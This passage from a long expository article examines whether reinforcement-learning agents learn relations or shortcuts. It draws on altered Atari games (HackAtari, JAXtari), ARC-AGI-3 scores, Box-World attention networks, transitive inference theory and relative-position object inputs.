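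If the agents had also gone on learning, they probably would not have recovered in the same time. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so 15 minutes is 54,000 frames, less than 0.03 per cent of the agents' training, which amounts to about 39 days of uninterrupted play. The study's title is therefore still defensible, since quick adjustment to a changed task is part of what people mean by intelligence. The objection is a bigger problem for the explanation that the agents learned shortcuts. An agent can fail because it learned the wrong thing, or because it learned an adequate rule for the original game and cannot adjust it, and a comparison with people who can adjust cannot distinguish between the two.

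An agent's score may also fall for reasons unrelated to any particular cue. A network's weights are fitted to the screens it met in training, and its output on other screens may be poor for no identifiable reason. The two versions of *Freeway* in the 2024 paper allow a rough estimate of this effect. Making all the cars one colour, which leaves their positions and speeds unchanged, lowered the agents' score of 31.4 by 6.8 points. Giving all the cars the same speed lowered it by 11.0 points, and a good part of that loss could be the kind that even a colour change causes. Agents that depend on a car's colour are certainly not using only the relation between car and chicken, but this is a different fault from following a lamp.

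Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues mention in passing a more extreme example, in which no misleading object appears or disappears. They rebuilt the Atari games from scratch and aimed for the same play, but they say that agents trained in one version do not transfer directly to the other because of small differences in implementation, or even just in how the program generates random numbers.

An agent that fails an easier game may still have learned a relation. For example, a *Freeway* agent might follow the rule "if a car is just to the left of the chicken, wait; otherwise go up". This rule depends on the car's position relative to the chicken, and it works for any car in any lane where the cars come from the left. If the cars are stopped, the chicken may reach a lane where a car is just to its left and wait there for the rest of the game. The agent has learned a relation, but a cruder one than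 "this car is about to hit me", which also involves the car's speed. A score of zero would not distinguish this agent from one that had memorised when to push the joystick.

How the agent fails is more informative than how much it loses. If it follows the waiting rule, the chicken should stop wherever a car stands close on its left and nowhere else. If the unfamiliar screen has thrown off the network, the chicken should hesitate in other places too. The tester can move the stopped cars to see which prediction holds. In *Pong*, the suspicion about the opponent's paddle came from a readable decision tree and predicted which change would hurt the agent's performance. Most of the performance drops in the larger study don't yet have such a specific explanation.

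In the 2024 paper, the researchers trained agents on the altered games, and the agents did well on most of them. This answers the simplest objection, that the altered games may be broken or unplayable. The researchers can answer the objection about unfamiliar screens by pointing out that people also see something new when the ice stops moving, and they cope. This shows that coping is possible, but not which of the several faults described above kept the agent from doing so.

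### Games rewritten in editable code

By overwriting memory, a tester can change only what is stored there, and most HackAtari variations switch something off. In *Kangaroo*, a tester can stop the monkeys from appearing but cannot move the ladders, because their positions are not in memory. JAXtari, the rebuilt collection mentioned above, removes this limit. Its more than 45 games are written in ordinary program code, so a tester can swap the ladders, replace an object's picture, or turn a bonus into a penalty. A single extra setting produces the version of *Pong* with the lazy opponent.

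A rebuilt game is useful only if it poses the same problem as the original. Delfosse and colleagues had one language model write a specification of each game from its manuals and documentation, and had another check the code against that specification. People then played the old and new versions side by side. In *Frostbite*, the check found code for a rule that no manual mentioned. Once the igloo is complete, the player can reverse the drift of the ice without losing a block. The human testers confirmed that the original game has the same rule. PPO agents also learned at similar rates in the original and rebuilt games, and they learned the same shortcuts in *Kangaroo* and *Bank Heist*. Delfosse and colleagues still warn that small differences in timing and collisions may remain.

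PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified games, with three seeds each, performed worse on most of the altered versions, including simplified ones and ones that changed an object's picture without affecting play. This extends the earlier finding to more kinds of change, though with one algorithm and only 10 million training steps in most runs. There was no new human study, so the designers' judgement is the basis for counting a change as easier.

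Speed may be the larger contribution. The rebuilt games run on a graphics processor in thousands of parallel copies, and a PPO agent that learns from pixels trains for 100 million steps in about half an hour on average. At that rate, a researcher who suspects a shortcut can retrain an agent with the cue varied and test it again on the same day. The comparisons needed to address the objections, such as a change of equal visual size that leaves the supposed cue alone, become fast enough to run routinely.

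Delfosse and colleagues also state a limit that applies to both HackAtari and JAXtari. Some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes score comparisons ambiguous. They ask researchers to report changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and to separate simplifications from harder versions. For example, removing the monkeys from *Kangaroo* makes the game easier in that nothing can kill the player, but it also changes where the points come from. A single average over all modifications would hide this.

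### Unfamiliar games and frontier models

Every agent in these Atari studies learned a single game and was then tested on altered versions of it. An agent trained only on *Freeway* has no experience of roads, animals or other games to draw on when the cars stop. Today's large, general-purpose frontier models have much broader training, so we can't predict from the Atari results how they would perform.

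*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a different test for these models, also calibrated on people. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks and competitions for AI systems, and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds to actions, and plan. The games avoid language and outside knowledge and assume only basic notions that people acquire very early, such as that of an object. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that no system can memorise them in advance.

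The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In July, ARC Prize announced that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16 per cent. On a single day in September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two results differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize uses the lower score, from the Standard harness, to compare models. The 37-point gap shows how much the score depends on what a model can retain while it plays. The models are therefore more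 like the human players in the HackAtari study, who could also learn as they played, than like the frozen Atari agents. A PPO agent in the 2024 paper saw only a stack of four frames at a time and could not keep notes.

These scores show that at least one AI system can cope with a game it has never seen, but not whether it has learned how the objects in the game are related. Suppose each key in a game opens the door of its own colour. One model works out this rule. Another tries the keys, notes that the first key opened the door on the right, and carries on from there. Because the benchmark aims to measure how efficiently a player adapts, trying everything blindly should lower the score, but a lucky first guess need not, and both models may finish with the same percentage. To tell them apart, a tester could swap the colours of two doors after each model has solved the level and see which key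 it picks up next.

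## New combinations and larger problems

A tester can also keep the rule of a task and change what the rule applies to. In the berry world, the six arrangements left out of training were new combinations of familiar squares. Adding a sixth square would make the problem larger. An agent can pass the first kind of test and fail the second. Suppose a policy stores a score for each of the five squares and steps right whenever the berry's square has a higher score than the agent's. If training has put the five scores in the right order, the policy handles every pair of those squares, including pairs it has never seen, but it has no score for a sixth square.

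### Box-World

In 2018, Zambaldi and colleagues built Box-World, a task that allows both tests. Each level is a room of 12 by 12 pixels. A single coloured pixel is a loose key, which the agent picks up by walking over it. A box is two coloured pixels side by side. The right-hand pixel is its lock, and the left-hand pixel shows its contents, usually another key. A key opens a lock of the same colour and works only once. One box holds a white gem, worth 10 points, and only one sequence of boxes leads to it. The agent gains 1 point for opening a box in that sequence. If it opens any other box, called a distractor, it loses 1 point and the level ends.

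A key may fit two locks, one on the way to the gem and one at the start of a dead end. To choose between them, the agent has to look ahead. For example, one lock may free a green key that opens a box with a blue key, when the room has no blue lock. Keys and boxes are placed at random, so remembering positions doesn't help. An agent that moves at random solves 2.3 per cent of levels with one lock on the path to the gem and almost none with four. Training levels had one to four locks on the path and up to four dead-end branches.

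The network receives a picture, not a list of objects. Two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, turn the picture into a grid of cells, each described by a short list of numbers. The network adds each cell's horizontal and vertical position to its list and treats every cell as an entity, whether or not it contains anything. A relational module then compares the entities using attention, an operation also at the core of current language models.

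For each entity, the module multiplies the list of numbers by three matrices of learned weights. This gives three new lists: a query, an attention key (unrelated to the coloured keys) and a value. To measure how strongly entity *i* should draw on entity *j*, the module multiplies the query of *i* by the attention key of *j*, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the two lists match. The module divides each sum by √d, where d is the length of the attention key, to keep the sums in a moderate range. A function called softmax then turns the sums for entity *i* into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 3, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Finally, the module averages the values of all the entities using these weights. For all entities at once, the calculation is

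A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, attention keys and values, and each row of A is the result for one entity.

Two to four sets of matrices, called heads, do this in parallel, so different heads can compute different relations. A small network then combines their results and adds them to the entity's original description, which completes one block. An entity's new description includes information about the entities it matched, so a second block can follow a chain of keys and locks one step further. After the last block, the network keeps only the highest value of each feature across all the cells, and a few ordinary layers turn these values into a probability for each of the four moves. One block was enough when the distractor branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more.

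Attention applies the same matrices to every pair of cells, regardless of distance. The control network had three to six convolutional blocks, of two layers each, in place of the attention blocks. Each layer combines a cell only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a key travels one cell per layer. What the network learns about a key three cells from its lock therefore does not automatically apply when they are six cells apart.

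| Levels | With attention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training, 1 to 4 locks | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 locks | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 locks | over 88% | 0% |
| 10 locks | over 88% | 0% |
| Key-lock pairs never needed in training | 97% | 13% |

The control had not mastered the training levels, so some of its later failures may come from a general lack of skill, as with the *Frostbite* agents. But this can't explain the whole drop in its success rate. Suppose the control had the same probability of choosing correctly at every lock, and the training levels were spread evenly over the four lengths. A 75 per cent success rate would then imply a probability of about 0.89 per lock. At that rate, the control should still have solved about 49 per cent of the levels with six locks and 30 per cent of those with ten.

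It is less clear whether the attention agent learned what it means for a key to unlock something, which is how Zambaldi and colleagues framed the test. A key and its lock have the same colour, so a comparison that detects equal colours will work even for a pair the agent has never used. Using this comparison is not a shortcut, because "same colour as" is the relation that matters in this game. It is not enough by itself, since both locks at a fork match the key, but it is much easier to learn than a general notion of unlocking.

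The researchers recognised this problem and repeated part of their analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, so that nothing in the picture linked a key to its lock. The attention weights still connected the two, but the paper gives no generalisation scores for this version. New pairs would not be a fair test here, since nobody could know which lock an unfamiliar code opens. Longer chains would test whether an agent can combine pairings that it had to learn one by one.

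The 97 per cent is also hard to interpret because the held-out pairs did appear in training, though only on distractor branches. The agent probably opened some of these locks while exploring, so the pairs were not strictly new. In training, they also always marked a dead end. An agent that learned to avoid them would do well in training but fail the test, where the only way to the gem is through them. The control may therefore have scored 13 per cent because it learned this shortcut, not because it was unable to apply "unlocks" to new pairs. If so, the attention agent's result is more impressive than it looks, because that agent ignored a cue that never failed in training.

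Results outside Box-World were weaker. Zambaldi and colleagues trained agents to gather minerals with two soldiers in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, then tested the agents with up to ten soldiers. The best attention agent generalised better than the control, but scores varied widely between training runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

### Transitive inference

In Box-World, the colours show which key opens which lock, but in transitive inference, a task psychologists have long given to children and animals, the items' appearance need not reveal how they are related. The learner finds out from separate comparisons that A beats B and B beats C, and is then tested on whether it picks A over C.

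With only three items, the test is too easy. A has always won and C has always lost, so a learner that counts wins will pick A without using B. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes the remedy that Bryant and Trabasso used with children. They taught four pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D, D over E), which let them avoid the two ends and make B against D the critical test. If the learner has practised every pair equally often, B and D have won and lost equally often, so counting wins no longer helps.

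An agent can pass the five-item test without a chain of reasoning. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* describes a class of models in which the learner keeps one value for each item and picks the item with the higher value. Values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A to E fit all four training pairs and also put B above D. This is the berry-world policy with a score for each square. The choice is relational because it depends on how two items compare, but the learner never combines "B over C" with "C over D". *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports neural networks that had no obvious transitive structure before training but generalised perfectly. Their internal solutions differed, so a perfect score does not identify the mechanism.

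Assigning each item a single value cannot capture a circular relation, as in rock, paper, scissors. Psychologists call the task of learning such a relation transverse patterning. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then the value differences A − B, B − C and C − A would all have to be positive, but they add up to zero. The learner has to store each pair separately.

Many real relations are mostly orderly but have exceptions. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, worked out how a simple network learns such relations. In their main example, nine items are ranked from best to worst. The network trains on all neighbouring pairs, plus one exception in which item 6 beats item 4. This makes items 4, 5 and 6 a circle, while items 1 to 3 and items 7 to 9 stay in order. A good learner should memorise the circle and still infer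 that item 1 beats item 3 and item 3 beats item 7.

The network has a fixed, random first layer. It learns only the weights from that layer to the output, with a penalty on large weights. What matters about the first layer is how similarly it represents different pairs. Let s be the similarity of a pair to itself, o the similarity of two pairs that share one item in the same position, and d the similarity of two pairs with nothing in common. Then

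α = 1 − 2(o − d)/(s − d)

At α = 0, the layer represents the two items separately, so what the network learns about item 2 in one pair carries over to every other pair with item 2. At α = 1, the layer represents pairs that share an item as no more alike than pairs that share none, so nothing carries over. Common networks with one hidden layer have α between about 0 and 0.3.

Cheng and Lippl prove that the network gives each item j a rank rⱼ. For an unseen pair of items j and k, its output is rⱼ − rₖ, and a positive output means that j wins. For a training pair, the output is

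m·y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ), with m = α/(α + 1/c)

Here y is the correct answer (+1 if j wins, −1 if k wins), and c grows as the penalty on large weights weakens. The network is therefore a weighted mixture of a comparing policy and a memorising policy. With α = 0.15 and 1/c = 0.05, m is 0.75, so three quarters of the output on a training pair comes from memory. At α = 0, the network can only rank, so it gets the circle wrong. It can only memorise when α = 1, which leaves it no basis for answering unseen pairs.

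Between these extremes, an exception can cause errors on pairs that do not involve it. The penalty discourages large ranks, which pulls the ranks of both ordered groups towards zero, so the rank of item 3 falls and the rank of item 7 rises. If α is large enough, or the penalty strong enough, item 7 overtakes item 3, and the network consistently gets that comparison wrong. Comparisons within each ordered group stay correct. Without the exception, the same network orders every unseen pair correctly for any α below 1. The penalty therefore makes generalisation across the circle worse here, although programmers often add such a penalty to improve generalisation.

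To see whether larger networks behave similarly, Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four small language models on the results of real and invented sports teams and on poker hands. The models generalised well when the relation was fully transitive. When it was not, they were mostly right within the ordered groups, with one exception, but their results across the circle ranged from good to worse than chance. When the researchers trained only the final layer of one model, a stronger penalty eventually pushed its accuracy on items 3 and 7 below chance, as the theory predicts.

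Neither the theory nor these experiments involve learning by reward, and the first layer of the theoretical network doesn't learn at all. The formula is therefore only a guide to what an agent might do. It does show that the choice of test pairs matters, because the same network can be right about items 1 and 3 and systematically wrong about items 3 and 7.

### Matched tasks without a rule

More complicated rules make results on held-out problems harder to interpret. A rule produces statistical patterns, such as red tiles that tend to touch other red tiles, and an agent can do fairly well on held-out problems by using only these patterns. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020), Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues therefore built control problems with similar patterns but no rule.

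Their game uses a seven-by-seven grid of covered tiles, each red or blue. The player starts with one red tile uncovered and tries to find the others while uncovering as few blue tiles as possible. On the rule-based boards, a program grows the red tiles into a chain, a tree or a loop by repeating a simple step. A chain, for example, extends in a straight line on both sides of the starting tile, so a player who recognises a chain knows where to click next.

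To make the control boards, the researchers trained a small network on the rule-based boards to predict the colour of one hidden tile from the other 48. They started each control board with random colours, then hid one tile at a time and sampled its new colour from the network's predicted probabilities. After 20 passes over all the tiles, the control boards closely matched the rule-based ones in their balance of red and blue tiles and in how often neighbouring pairs and triples had the same colour.

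The agents were recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. They learned from rewards over a million boards, with separate agents for the two kinds of board. This is a form of meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each of two groups of 25 people played one kind of board, without training.

People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule-based boards than on the control boards, while the agents uncovered fewer on the control boards. The first agents did worse than people on both kinds, so they might have just been bad at the game. Kumar and colleagues then replaced the agent's first layer with a convolutional one, which favours patterns among neighbouring tiles. The new agent beat people on the control boards but still lost to them on the rule-based boards, which a general difference in ability can't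 explain.

On rule-based boards, people picked red tiles more often in the second half of a board than in the first, as expected if they had worked out the shape. But the original agent's success rate fell in the second half.

A later, larger study, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), used eight rules, including symmetry, rectangles, pyramids and copies of a shape. It called the control boards metamers, a term for colours that look identical but consist of different mixtures of light. On average, people again did better with the rule and agents did better without it. Three other kinds of network also did better on the metamers. One of them, CoRelNet, works from a table of similarities between every pair of tiles, so a relational design alone did not lead the agent to the rule. However, the main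 agent did better on the rule-based boards for rectangles and crosses, and people did about equally well on both kinds of board for symmetry.

Some agents that had trained only on rule-based boards did better on metamers, which they had never seen, than on new rule-based boards. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents had learned the wrong thing for the rule-based boards. But metamers may be easier for networks. A network generated them, and they differ from rule-based boards because of its errors and its predictions for boards unlike any in its training. They may therefore contain regularities that other networks learn easily and people do not, as the researchers note. People also already knew what a rectangle was before they played the game.

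The comparison is therefore good evidence that people and agents play differently, but weaker evidence that the agents learned none of the rules. Control boards from another source, such as a program that sets only how often neighbouring tiles match, would help decide between the explanations.

### Policies for problems of any size

Planning researchers look for a general policy, which solves every problem in a domain. This is a more demanding standard than success on a sample of new problems. A domain fixes the predicates and the types of action, and each problem adds its own objects, starting state and goal. In the blocks world, a general policy must turn any arrangement of any number of blocks into any other.

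Such a policy can't choose from a fixed list of named actions, because "put block 7 on block 2" means nothing in a problem with five blocks. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) have the policy choose among changes of state instead, using a network that rates the step from the current state to a possible next state. If every unfinished state has at least one good step, and good steps never lead to a dead end or back to an earlier state, following them solves every problem in the domain.

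One approach uses a graph neural network, in which each object has its own list of numbers and related objects repeatedly exchange messages. The same learned functions compute all the messages, so the network can handle any number of objects without changing its weights. Policies trained this way with standard reinforcement learning methods generalised almost as well as those from combinatorial methods, which search for rules that provably solve every problem but become too slow when the training problems are large.

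Ståhlberg and colleagues trace the remaining failures to two limits that have little to do with the learning algorithm. The first is that message passing cannot express some distinctions. *Vejde* explains that these networks can tell apart no more graphs than an older procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. For example, suppose one problem has six identical objects linked in a single ring and another has the same objects in two rings of three. Every object in both problems has two neighbours identical to itself, so all the messages are the same and the network can't tell the problems apart. If the right action depends on the difference, training won't help. The remedy is to add derived predicates, which are facts computed from the original ones. Here, adding "reachable from" would be enough.

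The second limit is a conflict between generality and short solutions. Any blocks-world problem can be solved easily by putting every block on the table and building up from there. Finding the shortest solution is computationally intractable, so no policy that decides quickly can always find it, but a penalty for every step pushes training towards the shortest solutions. An agent may therefore fail on larger problems because of how it was rewarded, rather than because it couldn't learn the relations. Ståhlberg and colleagues address this conflict by changing the step penalties.

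The lack of a drop in performance on new problems can also mislead, because a policy may do equally badly on old and new ones. *Vejde* tested graph networks on eight domains with ten problems each, some of them held out for testing. On average, agents trained by reward scored about as well on the unseen problems as ordinary networks trained on each problem separately. On two of the domains, however, they did no better than acting at random or doing nothing.

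Even unlimited training data may not determine what should happen with a new combination of objects. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove that two models of how objects affect one another can agree on every arrangement in the data and still disagree about an arrangement outside it. In their road-crossing example, the first model's rule is that a car brakes if at least one of the signals that control it shows "walk" or a pedestrian is crossing in front of it. The second model's rule replaces "at least one" with "an odd number". In both models, the driver does the opposite of what the rule says 20 per cent of the time. The models make identical predictions as long as no car has more than one signal. If a car has two signals, both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the probability that it brakes is 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

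An agent that had learned the odd-number rule would fail a test with two signals, even though the rule is a real relation and fits all its training data. To pass, the agent needs an assumption that the training data do not contain. A designer can build one in, for example by making the network use only the highest value among the signals. Ejaz and Bareinboim provide a method for writing down assumptions about which objects influence which, and for working out which unseen scenes those assumptions make predictable. Adding training scenes with two signals would rule out the odd-number rule, but by the same theorem it would leave other rules that disagree only when there are three signals.

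## Agents given objects or relative positions as input

An agent that learns from pixels can fail an altered game because it never learned to pick out the objects, or because it never learned how they are related. Davidson (2020), in *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes representing objects as a critical ability that current agents lack. If that is the main problem, an agent given the objects as input should succeed at the altered game. If it still fails, it probably hasn't learned the relations.

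The larger HackAtari study included agents of this kind. Those that received a list of objects were almost unaffected when the researchers changed colours, but their scores dropped a lot on most changes to gameplay. Agents whose policies are decision trees lost less than 30 per cent of their score on nine of 15 games, whereas IMPALA, which learns from pixels, lost more than half on ten. Object inputs helped, but even these agents did not adapt as well as people.

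We learn less from the result for colours than from the result for gameplay. If a list leaves out colour, recolouring a car doesn't change the agent's input, provided that the tool that makes the list still recognises the car.

### The same objects as a list and as a picture

Besides listing objects, one can give them to an agent as extra channels in the image. A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a grid for each object that a recognition program detects. In a simple version, each added grid covers one kind of object and contains 1 where such an object is and 0 everywhere else. An ordinary convolutional network can take these grids as input.

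Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026), in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, report that object channels make agents substantially more robust on altered Atari games while keeping their scores competitive on the original ones. Agents given both object channels and pixels were more robust than agents given only pixels, and needed less training.

The same six researchers had earlier compared several formats directly. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained PPO agents on ordinary *Pong* and tested them with the lazy opponent and the invisible one:

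| Input | Ordinary *Pong* | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels | 21.0 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Pixels of the objects only, on a blank background | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| One grid marking all objects alike | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| One grid with a different value for each kind of object | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate grid for each kind of object | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
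| List of objects and their properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

All the agents had mastered the original game. The agent that received the objects as a list lost every point to the lazy opponent, even though its input included the ball's position. The agents that saw the same objects in a picture still won on average, though some of their results varied widely between runs.

Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to convolutional networks' preference for nearby pixels. When the ball bounces off the agent's paddle, the two are next to each other, while the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. In a list, the heights of the ball and the opponent are two numbers, and nothing favours one over the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with greyscale pixels also had a convolutional network and still scored −4.4. Removing the background must have helped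 too. An agent's failure with a list doesn't show that it can't learn relations, since in *Pong* it may have learned to line up its paddle with the wrong object.

Removing the background can also make agents fail. In *River Raid*, the player flies a jet along a river and has to avoid the banks. The formats that show only objects leave out the river, yet agents trained with them scored about as well as the pixel agent on the original game. In a variation with a straight river, the pixel agent's score dropped by 15 per cent, while the scores of the agents trained on objects dropped by 63 to 67 per cent. These agents may have learned the original river's course from the objects along it, or memorised it.

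The picture formats also did little to keep scores from falling when the rules changed. In *Freeway*, for example, scores dropped considerably when the researchers changed how the cars behaved.

### Measuring positions from the player

A list of absolute positions leaves the agent to work out for itself how far one object is from another. Derstroff and colleagues do part of this calculation before the agent sees the list. They choose one object as the anchor, usually the player, and subtract its position and velocity from those of every object:

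relative position = object's position − anchor's position

relative velocity = object's velocity − anchor's velocity

In the two *Asterix* scenes described earlier, the cauldron's relative position is (1,5) − (1,0) = (0,5) in the first and (3,9) − (3,4) = (0,5) in the second. Both objects have moved by (2,4), so the subtraction cancels the shift. Velocities don't change either, since they are differences between successive positions. The network therefore receives identical input in both scenes and must give each action the same probability. The designers built this insensitivity to shifts into the input, so the agent did not have to learn it.

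Suppose the same change is made to the berry world, so that the agent receives only the berry's square minus its own. The 14 training arrangements already include every possible difference, from −4 to 4 without 0. A memorising policy then needs only eight entries, and it gets all six unseen arrangements right because their differences appeared in training. If a sixth square is added, it gets at least eight of the ten new arrangements right and has to guess only when the agent and berry are five squares apart. This success would not show that the agent had learned to compare positions, because the input already contains the result of that comparison. If the input still included the lamp, the agent could also still learn to follow it.

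Subtraction also removes the player's own position and velocity. An agent may need to know its position when it is near the edge of the screen, for example. Derstroff and colleagues say this is rarely a problem because most of their environments contain fixed objects that can serve as landmarks.

### Results on Atari games

They trained four agents, pairing relative or absolute positions with one of two kinds of network. One was a transformer, which combines information about different objects through attention, as in Box-World. The other was a plain network that reads the object list as a fixed row of numbers. A fifth agent learned from pixels. They trained each agent with PPO on 13 games for 10 million steps, with five random seeds.

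To measure robustness, they use retained performance:

retained performance = (score on variation − lowest possible score) / (score on original − lowest possible score)

The lowest possible score in *Pong* is −21. The transformer with absolute positions averaged 18 on ordinary *Pong* and −20 with the opponent hidden, so it retained (−20 + 21)/(18 + 21), or about 3 per cent, of its performance. This measure does not show how well the agent played the original game. The same transformer averaged −11 on *Boxing* both ordinarily and when the fighters swapped sides, so by these averages it retained 100 per cent of its performance, although it had not learned to win the original game.

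The table gives interquartile means. The shift test moves the whole scene on the screen. The last column covers one HackAtari variation for each of ten games.

| Agent | Human-normalised score | Loss when shifted | Loss on HackAtari variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Plain network, relative positions | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
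| Plain network, absolute positions | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

Relative positions helped both kinds of network, and the transformer's average score rose to about that of the human reference player. The two agents given relative positions receive the same input before and after the shift, so their shift results confirm only that the subtraction works. Their small losses come from chance differences between test games.

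The researchers also shuffled the order of the objects in the list. This did not affect the transformers, but it reduced the plain networks' performance by 85 to 93 per cent, whether the positions were relative or absolute. A transformer treats the list as an unordered set, whereas a plain network learns to treat, say, the fifth number as the ball's height. Without this test, one could easily blame such a failure on missing relations.

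The HackAtari column is more informative, because the games themselves changed, but it needs to be read alongside the individual games. These are average scores on the original and the variation:

| Variation | Transformer, relative | Transformer, absolute | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
| *Pong*, opponent hidden | 13 → 14 | 18 → −20 | 17 → 17 |
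| *Frostbite*, ice moved | 261 → 215 | 258 → 118 | 285 → 46 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, another maze | 2,449 → 214 | 217 → 413 | 3,907 → 466 |

The transformer with relative positions lost 91 per cent of its score in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but its overall loss was only 4 per cent because a large drop in one game out of ten barely affects an interquartile mean. It did badly in *Ms. Pac-Man* because distances from the player don't show where the walls of an unfamiliar maze are.

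The pixel agent's loss of only 7 per cent is surprising after the large drops in the earlier HackAtari studies. It crossed the road as often when the cars were stopped, and it played *Pong* just as well without seeing the opponent. In the original SCoBots work, hiding the opponent reduced pixel agents to about the level of random play. Some of the difference may come from the choice of variations, since stopped cars can leave an easier or harder path depending on where they stand. In *Pong*, training on pixels apparently does not always produce the shortcut, so anyone testing a way to remove it should check that the original agent relies on it.

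Relative positions do not obviously explain the transformer's success in *Pong* either. After the subtraction, the list contains the heights of both the ball and the opponent relative to the agent's paddle, so following the opponent is still as simple as following the ball. Derstroff and colleagues do not establish why their agents came to rely on the ball.

The rise from 0.54 to 1.10 also depends heavily on the game. In *Asterix*, the transformer averaged 213,542 points with relative positions and 10,848 with absolute ones. In *Pong* and *Kangaroo*, it did worse with relative positions, though the *Kangaroo* difference comes from a single training run. It averaged higher than the pixel agent in only four of the 13 games and lower in eight, although several of these differences are small.

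*Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images* (Asai, 2019) raised an objection to earlier relational networks that also applies here. A relational design may improve an agent's score because the agent models its environment better, or only because the network trains faster. Every Atari agent in this comparison stopped training after 10 million steps, so the higher scores could have either cause. The robustness results are stronger evidence that the agents learned different things, since the two transformers scored about the same on ordinary *Freeway* but very differently once the cars stopped.

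### Table football and the choice of anchor

The researchers also trained agents on *Foosball*, a simulated game of table football in which each side controls four rods. Because the agent controls eleven figures, the ball served as the anchor for relative positions. The researchers trained each version with five seeds, then had every agent play every agent of the other versions. The transformer with absolute positions scored 73 of the 50,000 goals in its matches against the one with relative positions. A plain network with absolute positions scored 330 of 50,000.

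The first result is the better test of relative positions, because the plain network also received a different description of the figures. Both results are too one-sided to be luck, but they only compare the agents with one another and don't measure how well any of them would play against a person. The transformer with absolute positions also lost heavily to the plain network, so attention did not make up for using absolute positions.

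The researchers varied the anchor in a smaller game, *Tag*. The player must catch a moving target among five distractors that differ from it only in type, in an arena with two fixed landmarks. The player moves in the direction it is facing, so the calculation also rotates the scene to match the anchor's heading. The Atari and *Foosball* experiments leave out this rotation, and the researchers say those results are evidence only about shifts.

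With the player as the anchor, the transformer made 22.4 catches in 500 steps, against 1.8 with absolute positions. It also kept its score when the number of distractors changed without retraining, with 21.9 catches when there were none and 22.5 when there were ten. The agent had evidently learned to pick out the target by its type. Other anchors gave very different results:

| Positions measured from | Catches, transformer | Catches, plain network |
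|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Nothing (absolute positions) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

Measuring positions from a landmark worked no better than using absolute positions, even though it also keeps the input unchanged when the whole scene shifts. So that property can't explain the gain from measuring from the player or the target. Those two anchors help because they put the relation between player and target directly into the input.

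An agent that measures positions from a landmark still has enough information to work out where the target is relative to the player. If the player is at (2,1) and the target is at (5,3), the target is (3,2) from the player. Derstroff and colleagues point out that attention can compute such differences, but after 3 million training steps the transformer had not learned to catch the target this way. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an agent can be given the objects and still not learn the relation between them. However, the calculation is harder in *Tag* than in this example because the agent must also account for the direction it is facing, and the transformer might have learned it with longer training.

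A person who knew each game chose its anchor and so supplied the most important relation. The researchers suggest learning the anchor automatically or combining several. They also mention a more general network that would receive the offset between every pair of objects and need no anchor. They did not test it, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects. In their experiments, they also assume that the program that lists the objects makes no mistakes.

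### Rules that carry over to another game

A designer can give the agent named relations instead of numerical relative positions. In the game *Kangaroo*, Golivand and colleagues describe the player's position with relations such as "left of the ladder". This makes general rules easy to state but discards detail. They calculate that if the player is *n* steps from the ladder, at least 6ⁿ different screens match the same description (216 for three steps), because the player may also be facing either way, crouching or jumping. They warn that this can severely hinder learning when the policy must respond differently to some of those screens.

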